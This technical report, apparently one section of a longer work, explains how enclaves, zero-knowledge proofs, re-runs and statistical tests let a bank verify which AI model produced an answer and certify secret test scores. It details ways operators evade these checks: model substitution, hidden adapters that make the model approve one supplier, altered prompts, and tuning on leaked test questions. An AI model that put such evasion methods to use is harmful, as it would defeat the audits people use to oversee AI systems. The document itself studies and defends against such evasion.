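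### What a zero-knowledge proof relies on

#### Hard problems

The proof systems described above rely on different combinations of three assumptions: that a cheating prover can't find two inputs with the same hash, can't compute discrete logarithms, and can't predict a hash function's outputs. No one has proved any of these assumptions, but they are public and cryptographers have spent decades trying to break them, whereas a bank has no such record of public testing to rely on for MCHECK.

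A large quantum computer would break cryptography based on discrete logarithms but leave well-chosen hash functions mostly secure. Proofs built only from hashes are therefore safer for records that the bank wants to keep for decades.

#### Trusted set-up

Some proof systems have a set-up that uses a secret number, τ, which everyone must forget afterwards. The people who run the set-up publish τ in a disguised form, which lets a prover compute a disguised p(τ) for any polynomial p without learning τ. The disguised p(τ) is the prover's commitment to p.

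Suppose τ is 10 and the prover commits to p(x) = 2x + 3, so the hidden value is 23. A prover that knew τ could later claim to have committed to q(x) = x + 13, which is also 23 at x = 10. It could prove false statements this way, and the proofs would look normal.

To reduce the risk, many people can build τ together, each adding a secret and then deleting it. Forging proofs would take all of the secrets, so one honest participant is enough to prevent forgery. If the bank takes part and deletes its own secret, it doesn't need to trust the other participants.

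Virani (2026), in *AZR*, compares the set-up that three common families of proof require. Groth16 has very short proofs but needs a new set-up for each set of equations, so a developer who changed the model's architecture would have to repeat it. PLONK can use one set-up for many models. STARKs, which rely on hashes, need no set-up and should resist quantum computers, but their proofs are longer.

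#### The equations and the code

A proof shows that the prover's numbers satisfy a list of equations, often called a circuit. If the list is incomplete, a valid proof may support a false answer. For example, if a programmer forgot to limit the remainder in a rounding step, a dishonest prover could choose almost any result for that step and might change the model's output from "reject" to "approve".

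A language model needs too many equations to write by hand, so a program writes them, and that program may have bugs. The bank also has to trust the program that checks the proof. It doesn't have to trust the prover's software, because even a malicious prover can't make a false statement pass a sound check. This is an advantage over enclaves, where the bank depends on everything the server runs. The developer, however, depends on the prover's software to keep the weights secret.

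Formal verification helps, but only where the verified design matches the running code, which Anthropic does not promise for FlashProve.

#### The published commitment

If the registry gives the bank the wrong commitment K, even a valid proof will confirm an answer from the wrong model. A public log limits this risk, but someone still has to check that the first entry belongs to the approved model.

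### What happens to old evidence?

Suppose a dispute about invoice 318 arises in 2028, after someone has broken the method that the company used in 2026.

If the evidence is an enclave report, the bank has to ask whether the attacker could already have forged it in 2026. A public log that recorded the report that day would prove that nobody created it later, but somebody may have found a flaw before researchers found and announced it. The company also cannot later produce a better report of what was on the server that day.

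An output proof has an advantage here because whether y = f(W, x, r) holds does not change over time. If the equations used in the proof had a mistake, the company can correct them and prove the same answer again, provided it kept the weights, the input and the random numbers. This works only if the commitment K is still binding. If a quantum computer has broken K, the company could pick different weights that fit it, so a new proof would be weak evidence. An old proof reliably dated to before the break would still be good evidence.

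| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier trusts | The maker's chips, firmware and keys; all the measured software; whoever guards the server | Hard mathematical problems; any set-up; the equations; the code that builds and checks them; the commitment |
| Who could cheat | The chip maker, a thief with a chip's key, someone with physical access, or an operator who finds a flaw | A prover who finds a missing equation or a bug, everyone in the set-up acting together, or whoever controls the registry |
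| What a failure would look like | A report that passes every check while other software runs, or stolen weights and prompts | A valid proof of a false answer, or a proof that leaks information about the weights |
| Old evidence after a break | Doubtful back to the unknown date of the first exploit, and impossible to recreate | Doubtful if the equations or code were wrong, but the prover can usually prove the answer again |

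### Combining the two

Enclaves are cheap and depend on hardware, while proofs are expensive and do not. An operator can therefore run every response in an enclave and prove a random sample. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes this for AI services connected to blockchains. The operator puts down a deposit and loses it if a proof fails or if somebody else demonstrates fraud within a set period. The average cost of a response is

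cost of the enclave + ρ × cost of a proof,

where ρ is the chance of a check. The paper suggests about 1% and claims 99% of normal throughput.

Those two figures are hard to reconcile if the operator proves 1% of its responses. At FlashProve's ratio of about 72, this would add about 72% to the GPU time, though the proofs could run later on other machines. The paper's algorithm instead selects a batch of responses with probability ρ and proves only one response from that batch. With ρ at 1% and batches of 100, the operator would prove one response in 10,000 and add about 0.7% to the GPU time, which fits the claim.

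The version that proves fewer responses also detects less cheating. An operator that falsified every response would face a 1% chance of detection per batch and have an even chance of getting through 69 batches undetected. An operator that falsified a single response would escape detection 9,999 times out of 10,000. If a false approval gains g and the chance of detection is q, cheating loses money on average only if the deposit exceeds g(1 − q)/q. For a payment of $5,000 and q = 1/10,000, that is about $50 million. Proving 1% of all responses would reduce the required deposit to $495,000.

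It makes more sense to choose some of the proofs by what is at stake. Virani gives each request a risk score based on the money involved, its exposure to attack and the sensitivity of the data, and requires a full proof for the riskiest. For BERT-Base, a small language model, she estimates a 61% saving over proving everything, but several of her results are projections from other people's measurements. The purchasing agent's operator could prove every payment above $2,000 and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would still be necessary because an attacker might split a large payment into small ones to stay under the limit.

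In practice, the enclave has to run the exact whole-number version of the model that the equations describe, or an honest operator would fail many checks. Virani therefore requires operators to register a fixed number format in advance.

With that in place, the sample protects the bank against widespread substitution after a chip's key has leaked or its firmware has failed, even if no one has discovered the break. The enclave gives some protection if the equations have a bug, since an operator would also have to defeat the hardware to exploit it.

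The combination does not protect secrets if someone breaks the enclave. They can copy the weights or the customers' invoices, and every proof will still pass. It also does not catch a mistake that both methods share. If the audit firm approved a harness that drops the last page of long invoices, the enclave will report that the approved harness ran, and the proof will confirm that the model answered "approve" to the pages it received.

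## How does attesting a model's identity differ from attesting its outputs?

Identity attestation is evidence of which weights and software a machine has loaded, or which weights a developer has committed to. Output attestation is evidence that particular weights produced a particular output from a particular input.

A company can attest a model's identity without attesting its outputs, or the reverse. Suppose it loads the approved model into an enclave and gets a genuine report, but sends only one invoice in ten to that enclave and the rest to a cheaper model on an ordinary server. The report is true even though most answers come from the cheaper model. Or suppose the company attaches a valid zero-knowledge proof to every answer, but committed to the weights of a small model that it never showed the audit firm. Every answer comes from the committed weights, but the bank still doesn't know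 which model they belong to.

### Binding an answer to an enclave report

An enclave report made at launch lists what the machine loaded, so it contains nothing about invoice 318, which may arrive hours later. The public key in the report lets the bank connect to the attested software, but the bank can't use that connection to prove to anyone else what the software sent. Both ends of an encrypted connection hold the same session keys, so the bank could have written the transcript itself. An auditor who examines the payment a year later therefore needs a signed answer.

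Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes a way to produce one. His example is a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications and keeps the model and the scoring rules secret from applicants. The process has four steps:

1. At launch, the software in the enclave creates a private key for that session, and the processor's report certifies the matching public key.
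2. For each application, the software hashes the model's entire input, including the system prompt and the scoring rules.
3. The model writes its evaluation, and the software hashes that too.
4. The software signs both hashes with the session key, along with the measurements, the report and a timestamp from an outside authority.

Anyone with the signed record can trace the signature back to the chip maker and compare the measurements with a list of approved hashes that the agency published in advance. If an official later changes a score from 62 to 82, the evaluation no longer matches its hash. The agency has a conflict of interest if it also maintains the list, so Bicakci would prefer that an independent body do it. The paper proposes a design but reports no tests of it.

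The software could instead put the hashes of the input and output into the hardware's report, in the field that otherwise holds the nonce and the public key. *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), an unfinished IETF draft, specifies that the verifier looks for the hashes there. This method requires a new hardware report for every answer. With a session key, one report covers the whole session and each answer needs only a fast signature, which is better for an agent that produces many answers.

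Either way, the signature shows only that software with access to the key signed those hashes. If the harness signs any text the operator gives it, a valid signature is no evidence that the model wrote the answer, so the audit firm has to read the signing code closely.

The audit firm also has to check what happens to the input before it reaches the enclave. In Bicakci's design, a program outside the enclave converts each application to plain text and removes hidden instructions. The signed record contains hashes of both the original file and the converted text, so an auditor can repeat the conversion. Without the hash of the original, an auditor could not tell from the signed answer that the converter had changed 42,000 dollars to 4,200.

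### Linking a proof to a known model

A zero-knowledge proof attests the output but doesn't identify the model that produced it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) calls this guarantee "commitment-relative" because it ties the output to the weights the provider committed to, not to any outside reference model.

Even if the bank doesn't know which model a commitment K belongs to, proofs for the same K show that the weights didn't change between answers. To learn which model it is, the bank needs someone to link K to a known model. Anyone can do this if the weights are public. If they are secret, the audit firm could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, recompute K, and sign a statement that K belongs to the model it approved. An enclave could also compute K and report it, but then the bank would have to trust the chip maker as well.

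A product name that the developer attaches to K is an unverified claim. Gong and colleagues found that a valid proof over hidden weights does not show how much computation the provider did, so it does not support a claim about the model's size.

There are four possible cases for invoice 318:

| Identity attested? | Output attested? | Example | What the bank may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An enclave report and an answer signed with its key, or a proof whose commitment the audit firm has linked to the approved model | The approved model gave this answer to this input. |
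| Yes | No | An enclave report from launch and an unsigned answer | The server had loaded the approved model. The answer may have come from somewhere else. |
| No | Yes | A proof for a commitment that nobody has linked to a model | Some fixed weights gave this answer. The bank can tell whether other answers came from the same weights, but not which model they belong to. |
| No | No | An ordinary reply from a server | The company says the approved model gave this answer. |

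The second case is more useful if the bank is worried about mistakes rather than fraud. A company that has accidentally installed last year's model will find out from the report, but one that wants to cheat can send its invoices elsewhere.

### What counts as the same model?

A matching hash shows only that the things included in the hash are the same. Krishnan and colleagues define a model's fingerprint in one place as a hash of its weights, architecture and inference configuration, and in another as a hash of the weights and architecture alone. Under the second definition, an operator could change how the model picks its words without changing the fingerprint.

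For two deployments to behave as the same model, at least six things have to match. An operator can change any of them and keep the product name:

- Weights. Further training can change the model's behaviour. Krishnan and colleagues list as a threat an operator who trains away a model's safety limits and leaves its identifier as it was.
- Adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software adds to the main ones. For a matrix W with 5,120 rows and columns, it might store two thin matrices, B and A, and the model would then use W + BA. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 163,840 numbers, or 0.6% of the 26 million in W. The file that contains W keeps its hash, but the adapter could teach the model to approve everything from one supplier.
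- Numerical precision. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 changes most answers little. But if the model finds "approve" and "reject" almost equally likely, rounding can decide between them.
- System prompt. One added sentence, such as "treat invoices from existing suppliers as genuine", can change many decisions.
- Sampling settings. These include the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, and penalties for repeating words. A strong penalty might make the model alter an account number that it should copy exactly.
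- Harness. A new version might show the model only the first page of each invoice, or give it a tool for changing suppliers' bank details.

A fault in the sampling software can do as much damage as a change in the weights. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the model from choosing the most likely words. The model sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts, and the bug went unnoticed for weeks. They also report that when some companies served the open model Kimi K2, its tool use was only a 61 to 72% match for the reference version's.

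According to Otsuka and colleagues, most identity-related vulnerabilities are in an agent's configuration, because someone can tamper with the prompt, steal the credentials or abuse the tools without changing the model. An enclave can cover all six items if the approved software hashes every file it loads. A proof covers the weights and their number format, and it also covers the adapters if the developer included them in the commitment. It may leave out the sampling settings and the system prompt.

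### Comparing replies with a reference model

Many providers offer neither enclave reports nor proofs. If the advertised model is public, a customer can run a copy and compare its replies with the provider's. This costs little, but it gives only a probability that the provider is running the advertised model, and it covers the provider's replies in general, not the specific answer about invoice 318.

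*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one such method. The customer sends a prompt to the provider, generates about a hundred replies to the same prompt on the reference copy, and ranks all the replies, including the provider's, by how probable their words are under the reference model. If the provider runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its replies cluster at one end over many prompts, what the provider runs differs in some way from the reference copy.

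A provider can make detection harder by using a substitute model for only some of the replies. Cai and colleagues tried model equality testing, which compares two sets of replies. With smaller models, it detected a quantized copy less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, the false-alarm rate they had allowed. With larger models, it did no better than that when only 20% of the replies came from the substitute.

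A test that compares every provider with one reference copy may also falsely flag some honest ones, because they serve the same model with different temperatures, penalties and system prompts. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to separate these honest differences from substitution. A different temperature makes all the replies somewhat more or less probable under the reference model, while a substitute produces individual replies that remain improbable at any temperature.

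Their test gives each reply a score. Suppose that at some point the reference model would choose a likely word with probability 90% and an unlikely one with probability 10%. A word's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0.105 for the likely word and 2.303 for the unlikely one. The model's own choices have an average surprisal of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 and a variance of 0.434. For a reply with ten such choices, the expected total is 3.25, which is what a reply with one unlikely word has. A reply with five unlikely words has a total of 12.04, so its score is

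z = (12.04 − 3.25) / √(10 × 0.434) ≈ 4.2.

The auditor collects replies to 200 prompts, finds the temperature at which their scores are centred on zero, and counts the replies that still score above 3. In theory, about one in 740 replies from the genuine model should score that high, but unusual penalties and prompts raise the rate. Mei and colleagues therefore set the limit on high-scoring replies by running the genuine model themselves with 16 to 19 plausible settings. The test allows between five and eight such replies in 200, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

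They tried the test on 26 services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, and appeared to serve them honestly. The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for any service. To measure detection, they mixed real replies from other models with replies they had generated on their own copy of the advertised model. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that substituted 10% of its replies. Short replies had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

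| Advertised model | Substitute | Detected, short replies | Detected, long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
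| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test is good at detecting substitutes from other model families but poor at detecting the previous release of the same model. In the worst case, it detected only 7% of providers that substituted a quarter of their replies, even with 400 prompts. Adapted versions of the rank test and model equality testing did worse. Mei and colleagues set the limits for both to allow for the same honest variation, and neither detected any 10% substitution in the main experiments on short replies. An audit with the new test costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes up to eight minutes on a GPU.

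The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common cheating is. If 50 of 1,000 providers of Qwen3.8-27B replaced a tenth of their replies with ones from the previous release, a test with a 33% detection rate on short replies would catch about 17 of them. If the test falsely accused 3.5% of the honest providers, the highest rate for this model and length, it would also flag 33 honest ones. At 0.2%, a rate that 14 of the 17 Qwen services did not exceed, it would flag two. The 3.5% rate came from the model developer's own service, which seems to apply an unusually strong penalty for repetition.

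An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. One service that openly adds its own system prompt triggered the test in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Three services that ran Qwen with 4-bit weights almost never triggered it. The test measures whether the replies look like the reference model's, so it can flag the right weights with a different prompt and pass compressed weights.

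### Re-running a response

An auditor who has the weights can check an answer by running the model again on the same input. Karvonen and colleagues make this check strict by having the provider and the auditor use the same seed, a number from which the software generates all its random numbers. This leaves almost no freedom in the choice of words.

Many serving programs pick a word by adding random noise to each word's score and taking the highest total. Suppose the model gives "approve" a score of 2.0 and "reject" 1.5, and the noise from the seed is 0.1 for "approve" and 0.9 for "reject". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the correct answer is "reject". If the provider returned "approve", the auditor would record a gap of 0.3. A statistical test would not flag that answer, because "approve" is the more likely word.

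When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and most of the remaining gaps are small. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares this average with averages from set-ups it knows to be honest. The next table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty set-up has a larger average gap than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

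| Fault | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of attention values | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

An auditor who accepts false alarms in only 1% of batches needs about 1,000 tokens to detect the 4-bit weights reliably. The purchasing agent's answers are a few words long, so the auditor would have to combine many of them. The result would then apply to the whole batch and not to invoice 318 alone.

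Comparing the values inside the network takes far fewer tokens. The provider saves the model's activations and multiplies them by a random matrix, which compresses several thousand numbers per token into perhaps eight. The auditor does the same with its own run and measures the distance between the two results. In the same experiments, two tokens were enough for a figure above 0.999 for 4-bit weights.

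However, matching activations show only that the real model processed the text. A provider could produce the answer another way, run the real model over the finished text, and send the correct values. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would save nothing by doing this, since it would still have to run the real model. But they also report that a model reads finished text three to five times as fast as it writes, so a provider that wrote its replies with a very cheap model might save a good deal. They recommend checking both the words and the activations in important cases.

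Most commercial services don't let customers set the seed in a way that an auditor could reproduce. Customers can instead set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's fitted the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by using the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

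### Why rounding differences matter

An auditor who re-runs an answer has to tolerate small rounding differences, so a dishonest provider can go undetected if its changes have effects within that tolerance. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that one honest serving program differed from the reference about as much as a faulty set-up with 8-bit attention values did. They left the honest program out of their main results because including it would have made that fault hard to detect.

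*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces the differences to the order in which machines add numbers. The chip fixes part of this order. An A100, for example, adds eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations of GPU group the products differently. The software decides the rest, partly based on how many requests the server is processing together. The reply about invoice 318 can therefore depend on how busy the server was, though the content of the other requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests. Upgrading NVIDIA's GPU software from version 11.8 to 12.1 also changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%.

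None of this is random. When Cankaya kept these conditions the same, repeated runs gave identical results to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The only exceptions came from some programs for models with compressed whole-number weights, which let parallel parts of the GPU add to a total in whatever order they finish. An auditor could therefore demand an exact match if the provider recorded:

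- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format it used
- how it divided the work between GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests it processed together at each step

The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips. In a test on the attention part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million values exactly. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest ones. It is also slow, but the auditor needs to re-run only a random sample. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 replies a day from a large model would take roughly 30 server processors.

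*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports less success with exact repetition. Only 16 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on the same input matched token for token. The paper attributes the mismatches to the order of floating-point operations but does not identify which part of the software is responsible.

Providers could also remove the variation at its source. *Vosti* (2026) defines a serving system as deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and random state always give identical scores for every possible next token. It restricts the system to calculations whose rounding doesn't depend on how busy the server is, and reports that the system is about as fast as ordinary ones when most of the work is writing replies. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens in the usual way, then checks them with a fixed procedure and goes back to correct any that differ.

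If the system is deterministic and the seed is known, anyone who holds the weights can verify the output claim by re-running the model and checking for an exact match. The bank can't do this because the purchasing agent's model is secret. It would have to trust the audit firm that re-ran the model, or ask for an enclave report or a proof.

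## How can an evaluator certify a test score when model and questions are both secret?

Suppose the audit firm has written 100 test invoices, some forged with tricks criminals have used recently. It wants to certify how many the purchasing agent's model judges correctly. The developer won't give the firm the model's weights. The firm won't give the developer the invoices, because the developer might train a later version of the model on them, and that version could then pass the test without getting better at spotting new forgeries.

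To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send its questions to the developer's server, where the developer can read them. If the weights were public, the evaluator could run the test on its own computers. Contracts often forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but Trask and colleagues point out that the evaluator still has to trust that none of them reach the training data by accident. They read a 2024 study as finding strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. They also cite a 2026 study which found that leaked questions inflate scores, and more so for larger models.

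Developers rarely share a model's weights with evaluators. Some evaluators with close ties to a developer get access to the weights for certain safety tests, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models) to keep its questions secret.

A useful certificate would attest that the weights with commitment K answered the questions with commitment Q, and that the grading program with hash G gave those answers 96 points out of 100. The audit firm should publish Q before the test so that it can't drop inconvenient questions afterwards. If Q is the root of a Merkle tree, the firm can later reveal one disputed invoice and show that it belonged to the test, while keeping the other 99 secret.

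### One proof for each question

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that proves test scores for many kinds of model. It works in four steps:

1. The developer converts the model into a list of equations and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. The developer runs the model on all the questions in the usual way and saves the answers.
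3. For each question, the developer produces a proof that the weights with that hash give that answer.
4. The developer combines the proofs into a claim about the score.

The third step takes nearly all the computation. The developer can spread it over many machines, since the answers already exist and no proof has to wait for another.

The simplest way to combine the proofs is to publish them all with the answers. Anyone can then check the proofs, confirm that the hash is the same in each, and count the correct answers. They can also look for weaknesses that the developer didn't mention, such as a face recognition model with a high overall score making many more mistakes with women's faces than with men's. But a competitor could use the published answers to train a copy of the model.

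To keep the answers hidden, the developer can produce one more proof that checks all the others and reveals only the score. The marking then has to be written as equations too. For a multiple-choice question, let a be the model's answer and b the correct one, both written as numbers, and let m be the mark. Two equations are enough:

- m · (a − b) = 0
- (a − b) · u = 1 − m

Here u is any number the prover chooses. If the answer is wrong, a − b is not zero, so m must be 0 to satisfy the first equation, and the prover can satisfy the second by choosing u = 1/(a − b). For instance, if a = 4 and b = 1, the prover would choose u = 65 modulo 97, because 3 × 65 = 195, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. If the answer is right, the second equation becomes 0 = 1 − m, so m must be 1. The sum of the marks is the score. Without the second equation, the prover could mark a right answer as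 wrong, which would help it in any test where a low score is good.

It is much harder to prove that other kinds of test were marked correctly. If the model has to write a program, for example, the extra proof must show that the model wrote every token in the right order and that the program gives the right results when it runs.

#### What it cost in 2024

South and colleagues measured the cost of a single proof for several small models:

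| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Proof size | File the prover needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier for handwritten digits | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 21 kB | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 15 kB | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 41 kB | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

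Checking a proof was quick, at 2.69 seconds for nanoGPT and less than half a second for the others. But generating one for nanoGPT took 46 minutes and covered only one token. At that rate, a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions would have taken one machine 32 days, and nanoGPT is more than a million times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to proving time. nanoGPT has a quarter as many parameters as the image generator, but it performs four times as many operations and took 20 times as long to prove. South and colleagues describe proving time as roughly proportional to the number of equations, but nanoGPT needed less than five times as many equations as the image generator. Something else must have slowed the proof, possibly the huge file that the prover had to hold in memory.

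#### What proofs can do now

Newer systems have made some of these tests practical. FlashProve takes about 9.3 seconds to prove a run of 1,024 tokens with Maverick. If each question and its answer fit within 1,024 tokens, proving 1,000 multiple-choice answers would take one GPU about 2.6 hours and cost around eight dollars at three dollars an hour. The evaluator would receive nearly 19 gigabytes of proofs and need almost five hours to check them one at a time. FlashProve normally proves one token per request, which is all a multiple-choice answer requires.

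Agent tests are still a problem because the record of a single task can easily exceed 1,024 tokens. The score would also apply directly only to the version of the model that uses whole numbers.

#### The prover has to see the questions

Cheaper proofs don't resolve the conflict between the audit firm and the developer. The questions are public in the system South and colleagues built. They explain that a developer could hide the questions from the public by publishing only a hash of the test. But the developer would still see them, because whoever produces the proof has to run the model on the questions, and only the developer has the weights.

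The audit firm can still get one valid score if the developer publishes K before the firm hands over the invoices. The developer can then no longer change the weights, so it gains nothing by training on the invoices before it answers. But the firm can't reuse those invoices, and needs 100 new ones to test the next version of the model. If experts have to write the questions, replacing them can cost far more than the proofs.

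The firm should also insist on a single K, because a developer that committed to many versions could wait for the results and announce only the best one. Trask and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public chatbot ranking and published the top scorer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the company as Meta.

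Other cryptographic methods can hide the questions from the developer. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. South and colleagues rejected such methods because they don't produce a proof that the public can check.

### Signed records of a model's properties

Enclaves offer another way to certify a score. Developers already publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, training and test results, but readers have to trust the developer that they are accurate. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, measures and signs some of the results itself for models that developers send it. This works only if the developer is willing to share the model, and it covers only what Hugging Face can measure.

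*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the trusted company with an enclave. A program in the enclave loads the model and the test data, calculates the accuracy, and has the hardware sign the result along with hashes of the model and the data. The signed report also contains the program's own hash. A verifier who has read the program, and knows that it requests a signature only after doing the calculation, can conclude that the reported accuracy came from the model and data with those hashes.

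The same method works for other properties, such as the mix of people in the training data or the settings used in training. Duddu and colleagues also propose "inference cards", which link an answer to its input and model. They chose enclaves because the proofs available at the time were slow and suited only certain calculations. One system took 72 seconds to prove a single pass over the training data for logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network.

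A verifier can combine several records if they contain the same hashes. Suppose the bank has three:

- The audit firm states that the test with hash Q consists of realistic invoices.
- An enclave reports that model K judged 96 of the 100 invoices in Q correctly.
- An enclave reports that model K approved invoice 318.

Together, the records show that the model that approved invoice 318 had scored 96 on a realistic test. People must supply the first record, since no program can calculate whether the invoices are realistic. Duddu and colleagues therefore require the verifier to trust certain outside certifiers as well as the chip maker.

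Laminator assumes that the developer owns both the model and the test data, so the developer knows the questions. Keeping the questions secret from the developer requires an enclave that accepts secrets from two parties.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed such a system. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test questions and the program that runs and grades them. The developer does not see either. The process then has three steps:

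1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer can have an enclave compress it. The enclave signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
2. **Audit.** A new enclave starts and publishes a report containing its public key. The developer and the auditor each check the report, encrypt their files so that only this enclave can read them, and send them in. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall result, and publishes a signed statement about it in a public log.
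3. **Use.** Another enclave runs the model for customers. It downloads the statements from the log and shuts down if the hash of the model it has received doesn't match. With each answer, the customer gets a signed record that links the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

In the second step, the enclave runs the test program and the model in a sandbox, so malicious code in either can't change the hashes or the signed statement. Releasing only one overall result limits what each side can learn about the other's secrets. In the third step, every customer session starts with empty memory, so no data carries over from one session to the next.

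The enclave has to sign the result along with the hashes of the model and the test, or somebody could attach a different score to a genuine statement. Schnabl and colleagues write that the statement covers the result, but in their published pseudocode for the audit step, the enclave signs only the two hashes. A system built from the pseudocode would need to add the result to what the enclave signs.

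#### The Llama 3.1 prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and tested Llama 3.1 8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests: a broad multiple-choice exam, news articles to summarise, and conversations that might provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model outside an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

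| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In the enclave, 100,000 tokens took about 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU. Most of this delay came from using a CPU instead of a GPU, since the enclave made the CPU only 10% slower. The enclave also doubled the cost of using the CPU, mainly because part of the machine has to stay outside the enclave, which meant renting a larger machine. In the paper's summary, the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure is for the CPU without the enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

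These overhead figures are outdated. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to about fivefold, and the overhead later measured on GPU enclaves was much smaller.

With 500 prompts, toxicity rates of 2.0%, 2.4% and 2.6% correspond to 10, 12 and 13 toxic replies. A difference of three replies could easily be chance, so a test this small can't reliably distinguish rates this close.

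A developer should test the version of the model it serves, which is easier now that a large model can run in an enclave on several GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead test a compressed model and serve the original, using the signed link between the two to persuade others that the result is a fair approximation. But the link shows only that one model came from the other, not how similarly they behave. On the exam, the compressed model scored about seven points lower than the 16-bit one, partly because it also worked with a shorter context.

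With this prototype, everyone has to trust Amazon, which supplies both the hardware and the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each customer can rely on a maker they trust. This weakens secrecy, because a thief would need to break only one of the enclaves to steal the weights or the questions.

### Audits with several parties

Real audits can involve more than a developer and an auditor. The questions for the purchasing agent might come from a bank, the grading program from a university, and the rules from a regulator. Each might have something to keep secret. According to *Cove*, a framework published in 2026, earlier systems needed a new protocol for each kind of audit and had to establish trust from scratch whenever the parties or their files changed.

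Cove instead provides reusable computations, each attested by an enclave, that can be combined into a longer process. For the purchasing agent, one enclave might compress the model, a second might test it on the bank's invoices, and a third might run the tested version for customers. If a second bank wanted to add its own invoices, the organisers could add a test without redesigning the rest.

The paper describes three uses, in order of complexity: serving a model along with evidence of its tested capabilities, running a confidential test like the one in Attestable Audits, and checking capabilities between two parties. It also reports an end-to-end implementation of the confidential test on Intel TDX, with published code.

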